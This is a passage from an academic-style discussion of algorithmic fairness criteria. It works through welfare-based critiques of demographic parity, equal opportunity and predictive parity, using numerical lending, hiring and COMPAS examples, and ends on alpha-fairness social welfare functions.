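Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with profile 1 or 2, which means 70 people in group A and 40 in group B. To satisfy demographic parity, it can stop lending to profile 1, which leaves 30 borrowers in each group and costs it 50 × 0.10 = 5 units of profit. It can instead also lend to profile 3, which brings both groups to 100 borrowers but costs 90 units, so it chooses the first option. The 10 members of group B with profile 1 are masked candidates, and they lose their loans because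 they resemble people in group A.

If the third profile's chance of repaying were 79%, lending to everyone with that profile would cost only 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 units. The bank would then keep profile 1 and add profile 3, and both groups would gain. The results change again if the bank may treat people with the same profile differently by group:

| Chance of repaying, profile 3 | May the bank use group membership? | Loans to A | Loans to B | Cost of parity to the bank |
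|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 60% | Yes | 40 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 79% | No | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 79% | Yes | 70 | 70 | 1.5 |

The gap in selection rates is zero in all four rows, though the number of people who get loans ranges from 60 to 200. This is why Mittelstadt and colleagues object to reporting the gap alone.

The distinction also limits where Hu and Chen's result applies. Their classifier uses group membership during training, to check the constraint, but not when making decisions. In the setting Yang and colleagues studied, both groups can lose only with a classifier of this kind. The best classifier with access to group membership when making decisions would never lower the disadvantaged group's rate as the constraint tightened. Real classifiers can still lower it for other reasons, such as too little data or a constraint that only approximates parity, and such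 reasons seem to explain the failures in computer vision.

The finding is less of a setback for critics of parity than it sounds, because it guarantees only that the disadvantaged group's rate will not fall, not that it will rise. In the second row of the table, the bank makes 30 fewer loans to group A and the same 40 loans to group B as before. This is levelling down in Parfit's sense, and it happens even though the bank can use group membership.

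Yang and colleagues define the "disadvantaged" group as the one with the lower rate on whichever criterion the institution has chosen, which may not be the group that the law or the institution means to protect. In the earlier example where equal opportunity led a bank to refuse good borrowers from the protected group, that group had started with the higher rate among qualified people. It was therefore the advantaged group under this definition, and the one that could lose.

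The guarantee covers selection rates, not welfare. Yang and colleagues proved that when the classifier can use group membership, enforcing parity never raises the share of qualified people among those selected from the disadvantaged group and usually lowers it, because the institution selects people it ranked lower. This may not matter much to the people selected if selection helps even the unqualified, as a university place might. But in lending, some of the additional borrowers may default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

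The law often determines which case applies. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or sex, while doing so is sometimes allowed in medicine. A lender that wants to satisfy a parity criterion must therefore do so without explicitly using race or sex, the arrangement in which both groups can lose. Using group membership can also make predictions more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Wisconsin, which adopted separate risk assessments for men and women because women are less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records. A single score would overstate the danger women pose and could lead judges to treat them too harshly.

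## 2018 to 2025: welfare in place of counts, and the reply that parity is a special case

The results on levelling down show which policies to avoid, but an institution that gives up on equal rates still needs another goal. From 2018 on, several researchers proposed that it aim directly for welfare. The most conciliatory reply is that an institution aiming for parity already does this, provided that selection and rejection matter equally in every group.

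### Choosing a model without knowing who you will be

Rawls asked which society a person would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position she would hold in it. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked which predictive model developers would choose if they were going to be among the people it judges but didn't know which person they would be.

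In their example, four models set the salaries of five people. The last column is a welfare score:

| Model | Benefit to each person | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 1.00 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10, 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

Someone who cares only about equality will rank model 1 above model 4. But four of the five people do clearly better under model 4, and the fifth loses only 0.02. A person who might turn out to be any of the five would choose model 4. The score agrees with her:

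W = (1/n) × Σ bᵢ^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

Here bᵢ is person i's benefit, and the table uses γ = ½. Because the power γ is below 1, extra benefit counts for less the more a person already has. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.067 to a person's term, while going from 1.2 to 1.3 adds 0.045. The formula therefore penalizes the risk of ending up with little, and a smaller γ penalizes it more.

Rawls's own rule ranks the models differently. It depends only on the worst-off person, who has 0.80 under model 1 and 0.78 under model 4, so model 1 comes first. Heidari and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to negative powers, but γ would have to fall to about −64 before model 1 ranked ahead.

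Economists derive this family of formulas from a short list of conditions, one of which demographic parity violates: the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on people whose welfare is the same in both. Suppose a bank lends to ten more people in group B, which raises that group's selection rate from 20% to 30%. Demographic parity counts these loans as an improvement if group A's rate is 30%, because they close a gap, but as a deterioration if group A's rate is 20%, because they open one. Nobody in group A is affected in either case, so the welfare formula adds the same amount for the loans in both.

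I don't think this rules out parity. Anyone who believes fairness consists in how one person's treatment compares with another's will want the verdict to depend on group A.

Another condition, symmetry, is a problem for the other side. It requires the score to stay the same if two people swap places, so five salaries get the same score whether or not the two lowest go to the only two Black employees. A racial gap affects the score only to the extent that it leaves some people with very little.

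The study's experiments also define benefit by comparing the label a person receives with the label she deserved, not by estimating how well her life goes. On the COMPAS data, a person scores 0 if the model wrongly gives her the unfavourable label, 1 if the model is right, and 1.5 if it wrongly gives her the favourable one. Heidari and colleagues require roughly this ordering in general. In lending, it would mean that no borrower benefits more from a loan than one who will default, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed the opposite.

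With benefits like these, giving everyone the favourable label maximizes the score. Heidari and colleagues instead have the developer look for the most accurate model whose score reaches a chosen minimum. As they raised the minimum on the COMPAS data, the racial gaps in error rates shrank, but at the highest settings the model gave almost everyone the favourable label, which a lender with only 40 loans to make can't do.

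### Whose interest does a fairness criterion serve?

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) makes the more basic complaint that most fairness criteria reflect the interests of the employer or the bank. He opens with two invented cases.

In the first, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add the most to profits. It passes over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black, and promotes Emily and Greg, who are White. An audit finds that the algorithm expected Lakisha to have children and Jamal to look after elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profit as intended.

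In the second, a university predicts applicants' grades and uses a different cut-off for each demographic group, to partly offset the historical underrepresentation of minority students. John, a White applicant, complains when the university rejects him. An auditor concludes that the system is biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

Kasy thinks something has gone wrong if we call the first system "fair" and the second "biased". A welfare analysis would be based on how promotion affects each employee's income and status, and how a university place affects each applicant's later career. It wouldn't necessarily reverse the two verdicts, because a welfare function that favours the worse off may favour John if he is poor and the student admitted ahead of him is rich.

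The formal argument uses a model of hiring. An employer pays each worker a wage w. Let M be what a candidate's work would be worth to the employer, and m(X) the employer's best estimate of M from the candidate's recorded characteristics, X. To maximize profit, the employer hires everyone for whom

m(X) > w

If M is 1 for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified, this is the equal risk model of 1971, with the wage as the minimum chance of success.

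If an auditor finds that the workers hired from group B are worth more on average than those hired from group A, this suggests that the employer has been too strict with group B and could make more money by hiring more people from it. Economists use this comparison to test for discrimination. Requiring the two averages to be equal gives predictive parity, but under this derivation the employer's decisions are unfair because they make less profit than they could.

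An employer who could predict M perfectly would hire exactly the qualified candidates. Predictive parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would then all hold, even if the employer hired 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. Kasy proves that all three must nearly hold whenever the employer comes close to this ideal.

How much this proves depends on how close employers get to the ideal. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each is qualified, and the employer misjudges only 2 in every 100 applicants. If both are qualified people from group B who were rejected, the selection rate among qualified applicants is still 8 points lower in group B than in the other group. COMPAS was far from the ideal, since it wrongly labelled as high risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

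Outside the ideal case, the criteria can be costly. Equal opportunity cost the lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's study 7% of its maximum profit, so it is hard to argue that the criterion merely serves the lender's interest. But Kasy is still right that the lender's interest determines who counts as qualified. A woman who needs a loan badly but would repay it late has no claim to one under equal opportunity, because the lender wouldn't profit from her.

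Predictive parity fits the claim best, but imperfectly. In another of Kasy's examples, the wage is half of what a qualified worker is worth, and a test divides each group into an upper and a lower half. Everyone in group B's upper half is qualified, compared with three-quarters of group A's upper half and a quarter of its lower half. Hiring both upper halves is the profitable policy, but it violates predictive parity by 25 percentage points.

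Demographic parity doesn't fit at all. Its formula does not include M, and satisfying it cost Hardt and colleagues' lender 30% of the maximum profit. An employer that hires only the qualified, 60 from one group and 40 from the other, would have to hire 20 more people, whom it considers unqualified, to comply. Kasy accepts that demographic parity does not rest on merit. He objects that it ignores inequality within each group and that being selected is not the same as being well off.

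### Three reforms that make hiring "fairer"

Kasy would judge a decision rule by what it causes. Let U₁ be a person's welfare if the employer selects her and U₀ her welfare if it doesn't, which is her baseline welfare. Her actual welfare is then

U = D × U₁ + (1 − D) × U₀

where D is 1 if the employer selects her and 0 if not. Changing the rule changes D for some people, and so changes the whole distribution of U. A social welfare function then scores the new distribution. Kasy allows the function to give some weight to profit as well.

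Kasy and Abebe (2020) use this approach in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* to describe three reforms that achieve predictive parity but leave people worse off.

- *Better prediction.* Of the 100 people in each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. At first the employer can't tell candidates apart and hires everybody, since even group B's average covers the wage. Then it buys a perfect test and hires only the qualified. A job adds 1 unit of welfare, and everyone starts from zero. (The figures of 60 and 40 are mine.)
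- *Ending a subsidy.* Half of each group is qualified, and people in group A start 1 unit better off. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone in group B along with the qualified half of group A. When the subsidy ends, it hires only the qualified half of each.
- *Imposing predictive parity.* People in group B are worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the employer, in equal numbers, and people in group A are worth 1 or 2. The employer hires everyone worth at least 1. A regulator then requires the average worth of those hired to be the same in both groups, and the employer complies by dropping the weaker half of group A. Each person's welfare equals her worth to the employer, plus 1 if she has the job.

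| Reform | Average worth of those hired, A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Average welfare, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | 0.6 and 0.4 → 1 and 1 | 100% and 100% → 60% and 40% | 1.0 and 1.0 → 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Ending a subsidy | 1 and 0.5 → 1 and 1 | 50% and 100% → 50% and 50% | 1.5 and 1.0 → 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Imposing predictive parity | 1.5 and 2 → 2 and 2 | 100% and 75% → 50% and 75% | 2.5 and 2.25 → 2.0 and 2.25 |

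The welfare column shows that predictive parity can come about while workers lose and nobody in either group gains. It leaves out the employer's profit and whoever was paying for the subsidy, so it doesn't establish that all three reforms are bad overall.

Kasy and Abebe use these examples against predictive parity. Demographic parity does better on the first, because the new test creates a 20-point gap in selection rates, and an auditor comparing those rates would object to it. Comparing rates doesn't help with the third reform, since the gap is 25 points both before and after.

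Demographic parity fails while the subsidy is in place and holds once it ends, but ending it doubles the welfare gap between the groups from 0.5 to 1. The equal-stakes assumption is true here, since a job is worth exactly 1 unit to everybody. Meeting parity still widens the welfare gap because group B started with lower welfare.

A defender of parity can say that an employer is responsible for what its own decisions add to people's lives, and that after the reform they add the same amount to each group. Kasy and Abebe call this view "narrowly-bracketed". They would count unequal treatment in a group's favour as an improvement if it makes up for a disadvantage that began elsewhere. Fully equalizing welfare can require a lot of one employer. In a similar example of Kasy's, a job is again worth 1 unit and one group starts 1 unit behind, so the employer could equalize the groups' welfare only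 by hiring everybody from that group and nobody from the other. If the initial gap were 0.2, the selection rates would have to differ by 20 percentage points.

So under the equal-stakes assumption, parity is equivalent to the groups gaining equally from the decision. But parity leaves them equally well off only if they were equally well off beforehand.

### Parity as equal welfare

Baumann and colleagues work out exactly when each parity criterion amounts to equal welfare. They start from the same four outcomes as the expected-utility models of 1976, but with utilities that belong to the applicant:

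| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | w₁₁ | w₁₀ |
| Rejected | w₀₁ | w₀₀ |

Besides these four numbers, Baumann and colleagues ask for three more choices: which groups to compare, which people within them have a claim to the benefit, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Every standard parity criterion uses equality as the pattern, but it could also be the best result for the worse-off group or a minimum level for each group.

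To derive demographic parity, give everyone a claim, and suppose that selection is worth g and rejection h, whether or not the person would repay. Average utility in a group is then

h + (g − h) × P(D=1 | Z)

As in the earlier argument about equal stakes, if g and h are each the same in both groups and g differs from h, the groups' averages are equal exactly when their selection rates are equal.

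For equal opportunity, only people who would repay have a claim. Their average utility is

w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × P(D=1 | Y=1, Z)

and the same reasoning leads to equal selection rates among the qualified. The values for people who would default have dropped out, so they can be anything at all. Predictive parity comes from comparing only the people selected:

| Criterion | People with a claim | Values that must be the same in both groups |
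|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Selection and rejection, each with a single value |
| Equal opportunity | Those who would repay | A loan to them, and a refusal |
| Predictive parity | Those selected | Repaying a loan, and defaulting on it |

The middle column implies that, under predictive parity, people have a claim to equal treatment only if the lender has selected them. This supports Kasy's suspicion of predictive parity better than his argument about profit does.

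### What happens when the stakes differ

Each derivation holds only if certain values are the same in both groups. Baumann and colleagues allow for differences in these values and cite the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

In the opening example, where a loan adds 5 units in either group and a refusal costs 1 unit in group A and 3 in group B, equal average changes require

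−1 + 6 × (rate in A) = −3 + 8 × (rate in B)

With 40 loans for 200 people, the solution is about 9 loans for group A and 31 for group B, which leaves both groups about half a unit below where they started. Splitting the loans 20 and 20 leaves a gap of 1.6.

Equal opportunity fails in the same way. The lender selects 16 of the 40 people who would repay in each group. If the values above apply to them, their average change is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 in group A and 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 in group B. To raise group B's average to 1.4, the lender would have to select 22 of the 40 instead of 16.

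Equal opportunity can also miss a difference between groups when the stakes are identical, because it ignores everyone who would default. Suppose the lender also gives loans to 4 such people in group A and 20 in group B, and each loses 6 units by defaulting. Equal opportunity still holds, but group A loses 0.24 units per member to defaults and group B loses 1.2.

### A regulator who guesses wrong

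Whoever supplies the four utilities will get them partly wrong. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) study the consequences in *Protecting the Protected Group*. In their model, a regulator requires a bank to give two groups equal average welfare, calculated from the utilities the regulator assumes. The bank complies in the way that costs it least. The loans' actual effect on welfare depends on people's true utilities, which the regulator never sees.

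Demographic parity is the special case in which the regulator assumes that every loan is worth 1 unit and every refusal zero. Equal opportunity is another special case, but Ben-Porat and colleagues derive it differently from Baumann and colleagues. Ben-Porat and colleagues count everyone, including people who would default. They set the value of a loan at zero for those people and, for everyone else, at 1 unit divided by the share of their group that would repay. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a repaid loan is worth 1/0.6 = 1.67 units in group A and 1/0.4 = 2.5 units in group B.

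So equal opportunity has two different readings in terms of welfare. On the first, a loan matters equally to all qualified people and nobody else has a claim. On the second, everyone has a claim, and a repaid loan is worth 50% more in group B. A bank that reports equal opportunity doesn't say which one it believes.

Their main example shows a wrong guess doing harm. Suppose each group has 84 members, divided equally among three profiles:

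| | Profile 1: would repay | Profile 2: would repay | Profile 3: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 21 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Group B | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. It makes 56 loans in group A and 28 in group B. A loan is worth the same to everybody, so group B is worse off. But the regulator requires equal opportunity, which means lending to the same share of qualified members in each group. Group B is ahead on that measure, because the bank lends to all 28 of its qualified members and to only 42 of the 49 in group A. The bank's cheapest way to comply is to refuse 4 qualified members of group B, which leaves that group with 24 loans and gives group A no additional loans.

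Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint never lowers the worse-off group's welfare if the assumed utilities correctly identify which group is worse off without it, even if they are wrong in other ways. The bank's profit from each group peaks at the policy it would choose freely, and falls faster the further the bank moves from that policy. The most profitable way to meet the constraint therefore lies between the two groups' starting points. The bank lends to more people in the group that the regulator thinks is worse off, and every member who already had a loan keeps it. As in Yang and colleagues' results, the bank must be allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

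This result favors parity, because a regulator who imposes demographic parity needs to know only which group is worse off, and often that isn't in doubt. Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a numerical test for cases where it is. If the assumed utilities are never wrong by more than some factor, the constraint is sure to help as long as the groups' assumed welfare differs by more than the square of that factor. Suppose the true value of a loan always lies between two-thirds and one and a half times what the regulator assumes. The factor is then 1.5, and its square is 2.25. Selection rates of 45% and 15% differ by a factor of 3, so demographic parity will help the second group. Rates of 45% and 30% differ by a factor of only 1.5, so a benefit isn't guaranteed.

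The guarantee is weak where loans do harm, because the model assumes that a loan is, on average, never bad for the kind of person who gets it. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that allowing negative values wouldn't change their results, but I don't see how the guarantee could hold if loans can do harm. In the five-band example based on Liu and colleagues' model, the protected group was behind in both loans and average change in credit score, so the two measures agreed on who was worse off. Demographic parity still lowered that group's average score when the majority was nine times as large.

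### What the reply gives up

Someone who defends parity as a special case of equal welfare has accepted that welfare is what matters, and that equal selection rates matter only when they make welfare equal. If evidence shows that a refusal does three times as much damage in group B as in group A, equal welfare requires unequal selection rates, and the defender has to give up parity.

The objection that nobody can measure welfare also becomes harder to make. Assuming equal stakes means estimating the difference between the groups' stakes at zero, and someone who thinks such estimates are impossible can't justify that one either. A more modest position is that zero is a reasonable guess until someone produces a better one, and Ben-Porat and colleagues' test gives an idea of how far off that guess can safely be. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*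 (2022), a companion to Baumann and colleagues' paper, goes further and recommends that institutions write down what the people involved value and derive a criterion from that, instead of picking one from the standard list.

Critics and defenders of parity need the same evidence about how selection and rejection affect people, and Kasy and Abebe provide some limited evidence from the COMPAS data. They estimated how a defendant's risk score affects how many days he spends in jail, then compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every White defendant's by the same amount. In the other, they gave the top score of 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and the bottom score of 1 to everyone else.

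| Scores | Labelled medium or high risk, Black and White | Reoffended among those labelled, Black and White | Average days in jail, Black and White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 49% and 47% | 67% and 55% | 49 and 37 |
| Actual | 59% and 35% | 64% and 60% | 53 and 29 |
| Perfect prediction | 52% and 40% | 100% and 100% | 66 and 43 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next, while the racial gap in jail time rises from 12 days to about 23 at the first step and then stays there. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between the groups rises at each step, but their figures show a rise only at the first. At the second step, inequality grows among defendants generally, and the range covering the middle half of them widens from 25 days to 60.

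The first column is the one that matters for the equal-stakes assumption. Perfect prediction halves the gap in labels, from 24 points to 12, but the gap in jail time hardly changes. This is probably because all reoffenders now score 10, where many had scored 5 or 6, so the same label brings a longer stay. These rough estimates assume that defendants with the same race, age, charge and record received higher or lower scores more or less at random, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about checking the stakes once and relying on counts from then on, because a new scoring system can change how much the label harms a person.

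## 2024: testing parity measures against a social welfare function

Baumann, Ben-Porat and their colleagues started from parity criteria and worked out what each one assumes about welfare. Chen and colleagues instead started from a social welfare function that does not include group membership. They worked out whom an institution should select to maximize it, then checked whether that selection satisfied any parity criterion. They found that it can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity under certain conditions, but often satisfies neither.

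They also hoped to resolve disputes over which criterion to use, like the one over COMPAS. Their paper uses the name "equalized odds" for equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified people only.

### One number for how much the worse off count

The function they chose is alpha fairness:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log(uᵢ) when α = 1

Every utility uᵢ must be positive, and α must be zero or greater. When α is 0, the formula is the sum of utilities. As α grows towards infinity, the ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off person, as under the Rawlsian rule. The case α = 1 is known as proportional fairness, or the Nash bargaining solution, and engineers use it to share capacity on communication networks. Heidari and colleagues' veil-of-ignorance score belongs to the same family, with γ equal to 1 − α.

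The scores are hard to interpret directly. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an equivalent version, which raises the average of uᵢ^(1−α) to the power 1/(1−α). The result is a level of welfare that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For two people with utilities of 1 and 9, it comes out as follows:

| Alpha | Equally good level for both | Units the better-off person could lose per unit the other gains |
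|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| ½ | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 81 |
| Infinity | 1 | No limit |

The last column applies to small changes and comes from a formula in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021). If one person has uⱼ and a worse-off person has uᵢ, a gain of one unit for the worse-off person makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for the better-off person.

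### Whom to select

Let bᵢ be person i's baseline welfare and aᵢ her selection benefit. Start from the score the institution would get by selecting nobody. Selecting person i raises it by

Δᵢ = [(bᵢ + aᵢ)^(1−α) − bᵢ^(1−α)] / (1 − α), or log((bᵢ + aᵢ)/bᵢ) when α = 1

This amount doesn't depend on who else gets a place. An institution with m places therefore gets the highest score by selecting the m applicants with the largest Δ.

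Suppose there is one place and two applicants. Person A has a baseline of 2 and a benefit of 1. Person B has a baseline of 1 and a benefit of 0.6.

| Alpha | Δ for A | Δ for B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | A |
| ½ | 0.636 | 0.530 | A |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.470 | B |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.375 | B |

The choice switches from A to B as alpha rises past about 0.78, because B's lower starting point then outweighs A's larger benefit.

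This procedure has no mechanism for spreading places across groups. In the opening example, group B has the larger benefit and the lower baseline, so its Δ is higher at every alpha and it gets all 40 loans. The priority-weighted sum of group averages was highest when group A got eight of them.

Davis suggests in a university press release, *Tepper School Study Offers a Better Way to Make AI Fairer*, that the method can lead to better outcomes for everyone. This is impossible in the model because the number of places is fixed.

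### Two groups with a spread of benefits

Individual baselines and benefits alone show little about groups, so Chen and colleagues added assumptions about each group. Everyone in the protected group has the same baseline, b, and everyone else has a higher one, B. Benefits within each group are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and the institution selects the people with the largest benefits first.

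If it selects a share S of the majority, the last person it takes has a benefit of

A(S) = (1 − S) × A_max + S × A_min

and a(s) is the corresponding benefit in the protected group, where the selection rate is s. The two rates have to use up the available places. If the protected group makes up a share β of all applicants and the institution can select a share σ of them, then (1 − β)S + βs = σ.

The institution should keep moving places from one group to the other until the last person selected in each has the same Δ. At that point no further move raises the score. Sometimes, as with the lender above, the two values never become equal, because one group's Δ stays higher until the places run out or everyone in that group has a place.

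Demographic parity means that S and s both equal σ. It maximizes the welfare function only if, at that common rate, the last person selected from each group has the same Δ. Chen and colleagues treat this condition as an equation for alpha and ask how much extra weight on the worse off would lead an institution to choose parity.

### Interviews, university places and mortgages

They worked through three scenarios:

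| Scenario | Benefits in the majority | Benefits in the protected group | The situation it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job interviews | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 | Protected applicants gain somewhat less, because employers are less likely to hire them after the interview |
| 2. University places | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | Some talented, poor applicants gain more than anyone else |
| 3. Mortgages | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | Many protected applicants would lose by being selected, for instance through eviction after a default |

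When the employer in the first scenario can interview 60% of applicants, parity is the best policy at an alpha of 0.833. The last person interviewed from the majority gains 0.9, while the last from the protected group gains 0.52 but starts from a lower baseline. At this alpha, the two gains count equally.

Chen and colleagues don't state the baselines behind their curves. Baselines of 2 and 1 reproduce the pattern well, with parity in the first scenario at about 0.82. If the protected group is also a third of the applicants, which fits the paper's qualification rates, an institution that selects 60% of everyone should choose these rates:

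| Scenario | Majority and protected, alpha 0 | Majority and protected, alpha 1 | Alpha that gives parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job interviews | 75% and 31% | 57% and 67% | 0.82 |
| 2. University places | 65% and 49% | 48% and 84% | 0.29 |
| 3. Mortgages | 77% and 26% | 68% and 45% | 2.45 |

In the first two scenarios, setting alpha to 1 justifies a higher selection rate in the protected group because log((b + a)/b) depends only on a/b, the benefit as a proportion of the baseline. Someone whose baseline is half as high needs only half the benefit to have an equal claim to selection. At equal selection rates in the interview scenario, the last person selected gains 45% of their baseline in the majority and 52% in the protected group, so the employer should go further down the protected group's list.

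Chen and colleagues conclude that parity "achieves a rather modest degree of fairness" once utilities count. Anyone who accepts an alpha of 1 and the figures for interviews should think that parity does too little for the protected group, whereas its critics often think it does too much.

Equal rates require a smaller alpha for university places than for interviews, although rejection harms some protected applicants more in university admissions. Chen and colleagues explain that the plain sum of utilities already counts the large benefit these applicants would get from a place, so less extra weight is needed. In every scenario, the required alpha rises with the number of places, because parity then means selecting protected applicants who benefit little.

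The mortgage scenario is different because a third of the protected group would be worse off with a mortgage. If the bank lends to 80% of all applicants, parity means lending to 80% of the protected group, and the last of those borrowers loses 0.2 units. That rate is not optimal at any value of alpha, because a loan that lowers someone's utility lowers the welfare score however much weight she has. As alpha rises, the protected group's rate approaches two-thirds and goes no higher. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm with credit scores.

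Chen and colleagues' claim that alpha fairness never endorses harmful choices has a small exception, because their institution must fill a fixed number of places. If the mortgage lender had to approve more than about 89% of applicants, it would run out of people who benefit and have to lend to some who don't.

### What happens to the other two criteria

Equal opportunity and predictive parity depend on who is qualified. Chen and colleagues assume that the qualified people in each group are the ones with the largest selection benefits, so the institution takes all of them before it takes anyone unqualified. Let Q and q be the qualified shares of the majority and the protected group. Then in the protected group:

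- The selection rate among the qualified is s/q, or 1 if s is larger than q.
- The qualified share of the people selected is q/s, or 1 if s is smaller than q.

Suppose 65% of the majority and 50% of the protected group are qualified, which is 60% of all applicants. If the institution can select only 25% of all applicants, it can satisfy equal opportunity only by selecting 27% of the majority and 21% of the protected group. But it will satisfy predictive parity at any selection rate up to 50% in the protected group, because everyone it selects is qualified. Predictive parity therefore gives the institution very little guidance on how many people to select from each group.

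With places for 80% of applicants, equal opportunity instead holds over a wide range of selection rates, because every qualified person gets in as long as the protected group's rate is at least 50% and the majority's is at least 65%. Predictive parity holds only when the protected group's rate is 67% and the majority's is 87%.

At exactly 60%, the institution satisfies either criterion only by selecting all the qualified people and nobody else. In the interview scenario with baselines of 2 and 1, that is the best policy at an alpha of about 0.55. At alpha 1, the employer should interview all the qualified protected applicants and some unqualified ones too, and turn away 13% of the qualified majority applicants. This policy violates both equal opportunity and predictive parity but is still the best available by that measure of welfare.

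Chen and colleagues conclude that predictive parity is of limited usefulness. Chen and Hooker had already doubted it in their 2021 guide for a more practical reason. Of the 19 fairness criteria they surveyed, only predictive parity led to an optimization problem they thought might be too hard to solve.

### How much depends on the shape of the groups

The finding about alpha 1 depends on benefits being spread evenly. Chen and colleagues say that an uneven spread would be more realistic but would give basically the same qualitative results. They are right about the general direction, because a higher alpha never moves places away from the group with the lower baseline as long as being selected helps people.

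In a variant of the interview scenario, half of the majority gain 1.5 and half gain 0.5, while half of the protected group gain 1 and half gain 0.2. The extremes and averages are the same as before. With alpha at 1, the employer first takes the upper half of each group. It then fills the remaining places from the majority, because their lower half gain 25% on their baseline and the protected group's lower half gain 20%. The selection rates are 65% for the majority and 50% for the protected group, compared with 57% and 67% when gains were spread evenly.

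Giving each group a single baseline has a similar effect. Every member of the protected group then starts out worse off than every member of the majority, which is not true of any real pair of groups. Suppose instead that a quarter of the majority have the protected group's baseline of 1, and benefits are evenly spread as in the original scenario. At alpha 1, the employer should interview 98% of those poorer majority applicants, 47% of the richer ones and 61% of the protected group. The majority's overall rate is 60%, so demographic parity nearly holds.

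The general rule for individuals still works in such cases, because it uses each person's own baseline and benefit. But the conclusions about groups change, so determining whether alpha fairness supports parity in a particular city's mortgage market requires the actual distribution of baselines and benefits.

The assumption that the qualified benefit most is plausible for mortgages, because defaulting harms the borrower. It is less plausible for university places, because a rich applicant who is certain to graduate may have many other good options. If benefits were unrelated to qualification, the selection rate among the qualified in each group would equal that group's overall selection rate. Equal opportunity would then hold exactly when demographic parity did, and predictive parity would hold only if the groups had equal shares of qualified people.

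### Where zero is

If we add 10 to every utility in the case of persons A and B, A's utility goes from 12 to 13 if she gets the place, and B's goes from 11 to 11.6 if B gets it. Their benefits are unchanged, and so is the gap between A and B. But log(13/12) is 0.080 and log(11.6/11) is 0.053, so at alpha 1 the place goes to A again. B gets it only if alpha is above about 5.1.

Multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change the choice, so alpha fairness doesn't require a particular unit of welfare. But unless alpha is zero, it does require a meaningful zero point. Income has one, but it is much less clear what it would mean for someone's welfare to be zero, or for one person to have twice as much welfare as another.

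The same shift reverses the result for interviews:

| Baselines, majority and protected | Selection rates at alpha 1 | Alpha that gives parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 57% and 67% | 0.82 |
| 12 and 11 | 72% and 36% | 5.5 |

This is a serious problem for the claim that parity is a modest standard. Chen and colleagues require positive utilities because their formula isn't defined for others, and they say an analyst can meet this requirement by shifting the whole scale upwards. The second row applies such a shift, and parity looks very demanding there. Alpha 1 favours the protected group in this scenario only if that group's baseline is less than 58% of the majority's. If the baseline stands for how well someone's whole life is going, that would be a very large gap.

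Other social welfare functions avoid the difficulty. Adding 10 to everyone's utility doesn't affect the ranking under the plain sum, the Rawlsian rule or the priority-weighted sum of group averages. Nor does it affect one that Hooker proposed with H. P. Williams in 2012, which *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* lists among the alternatives to alpha fairness:

W = (n − 1)T + Σ max(uᵢ − T, u_min)

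Here u_min is the lowest utility and T is a threshold. Anyone whose utility is within T of u_min counts as disadvantaged and gets special priority. Both before and after the shift, A gets the place when T is below 0.8, and B gets it when T is above 0.8.

The threshold is also easier than alpha to explain to a bank or a university, but it has to be stated in units of welfare. Among the people who count as disadvantaged under it, only the welfare of the worst off affects the score. Chen and Hooker later developed versions that include the others' welfare.

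### The case for alpha fairness

Chen and colleagues say they set out to explore what alpha fairness implies, not to defend it. They point out that others have defended it for over 70 years, including two Nobel laureates, Nash and John Harsanyi. In 1950 Nash derived the alpha 1 rule for two people from a short list of axioms. Harsanyi, Ariel Rubinstein and Ken Binmore showed that certain rational bargaining procedures lead to the same result, and Tian Lan and colleagues later derived the whole alpha fairness family from axioms about sharing network capacity.

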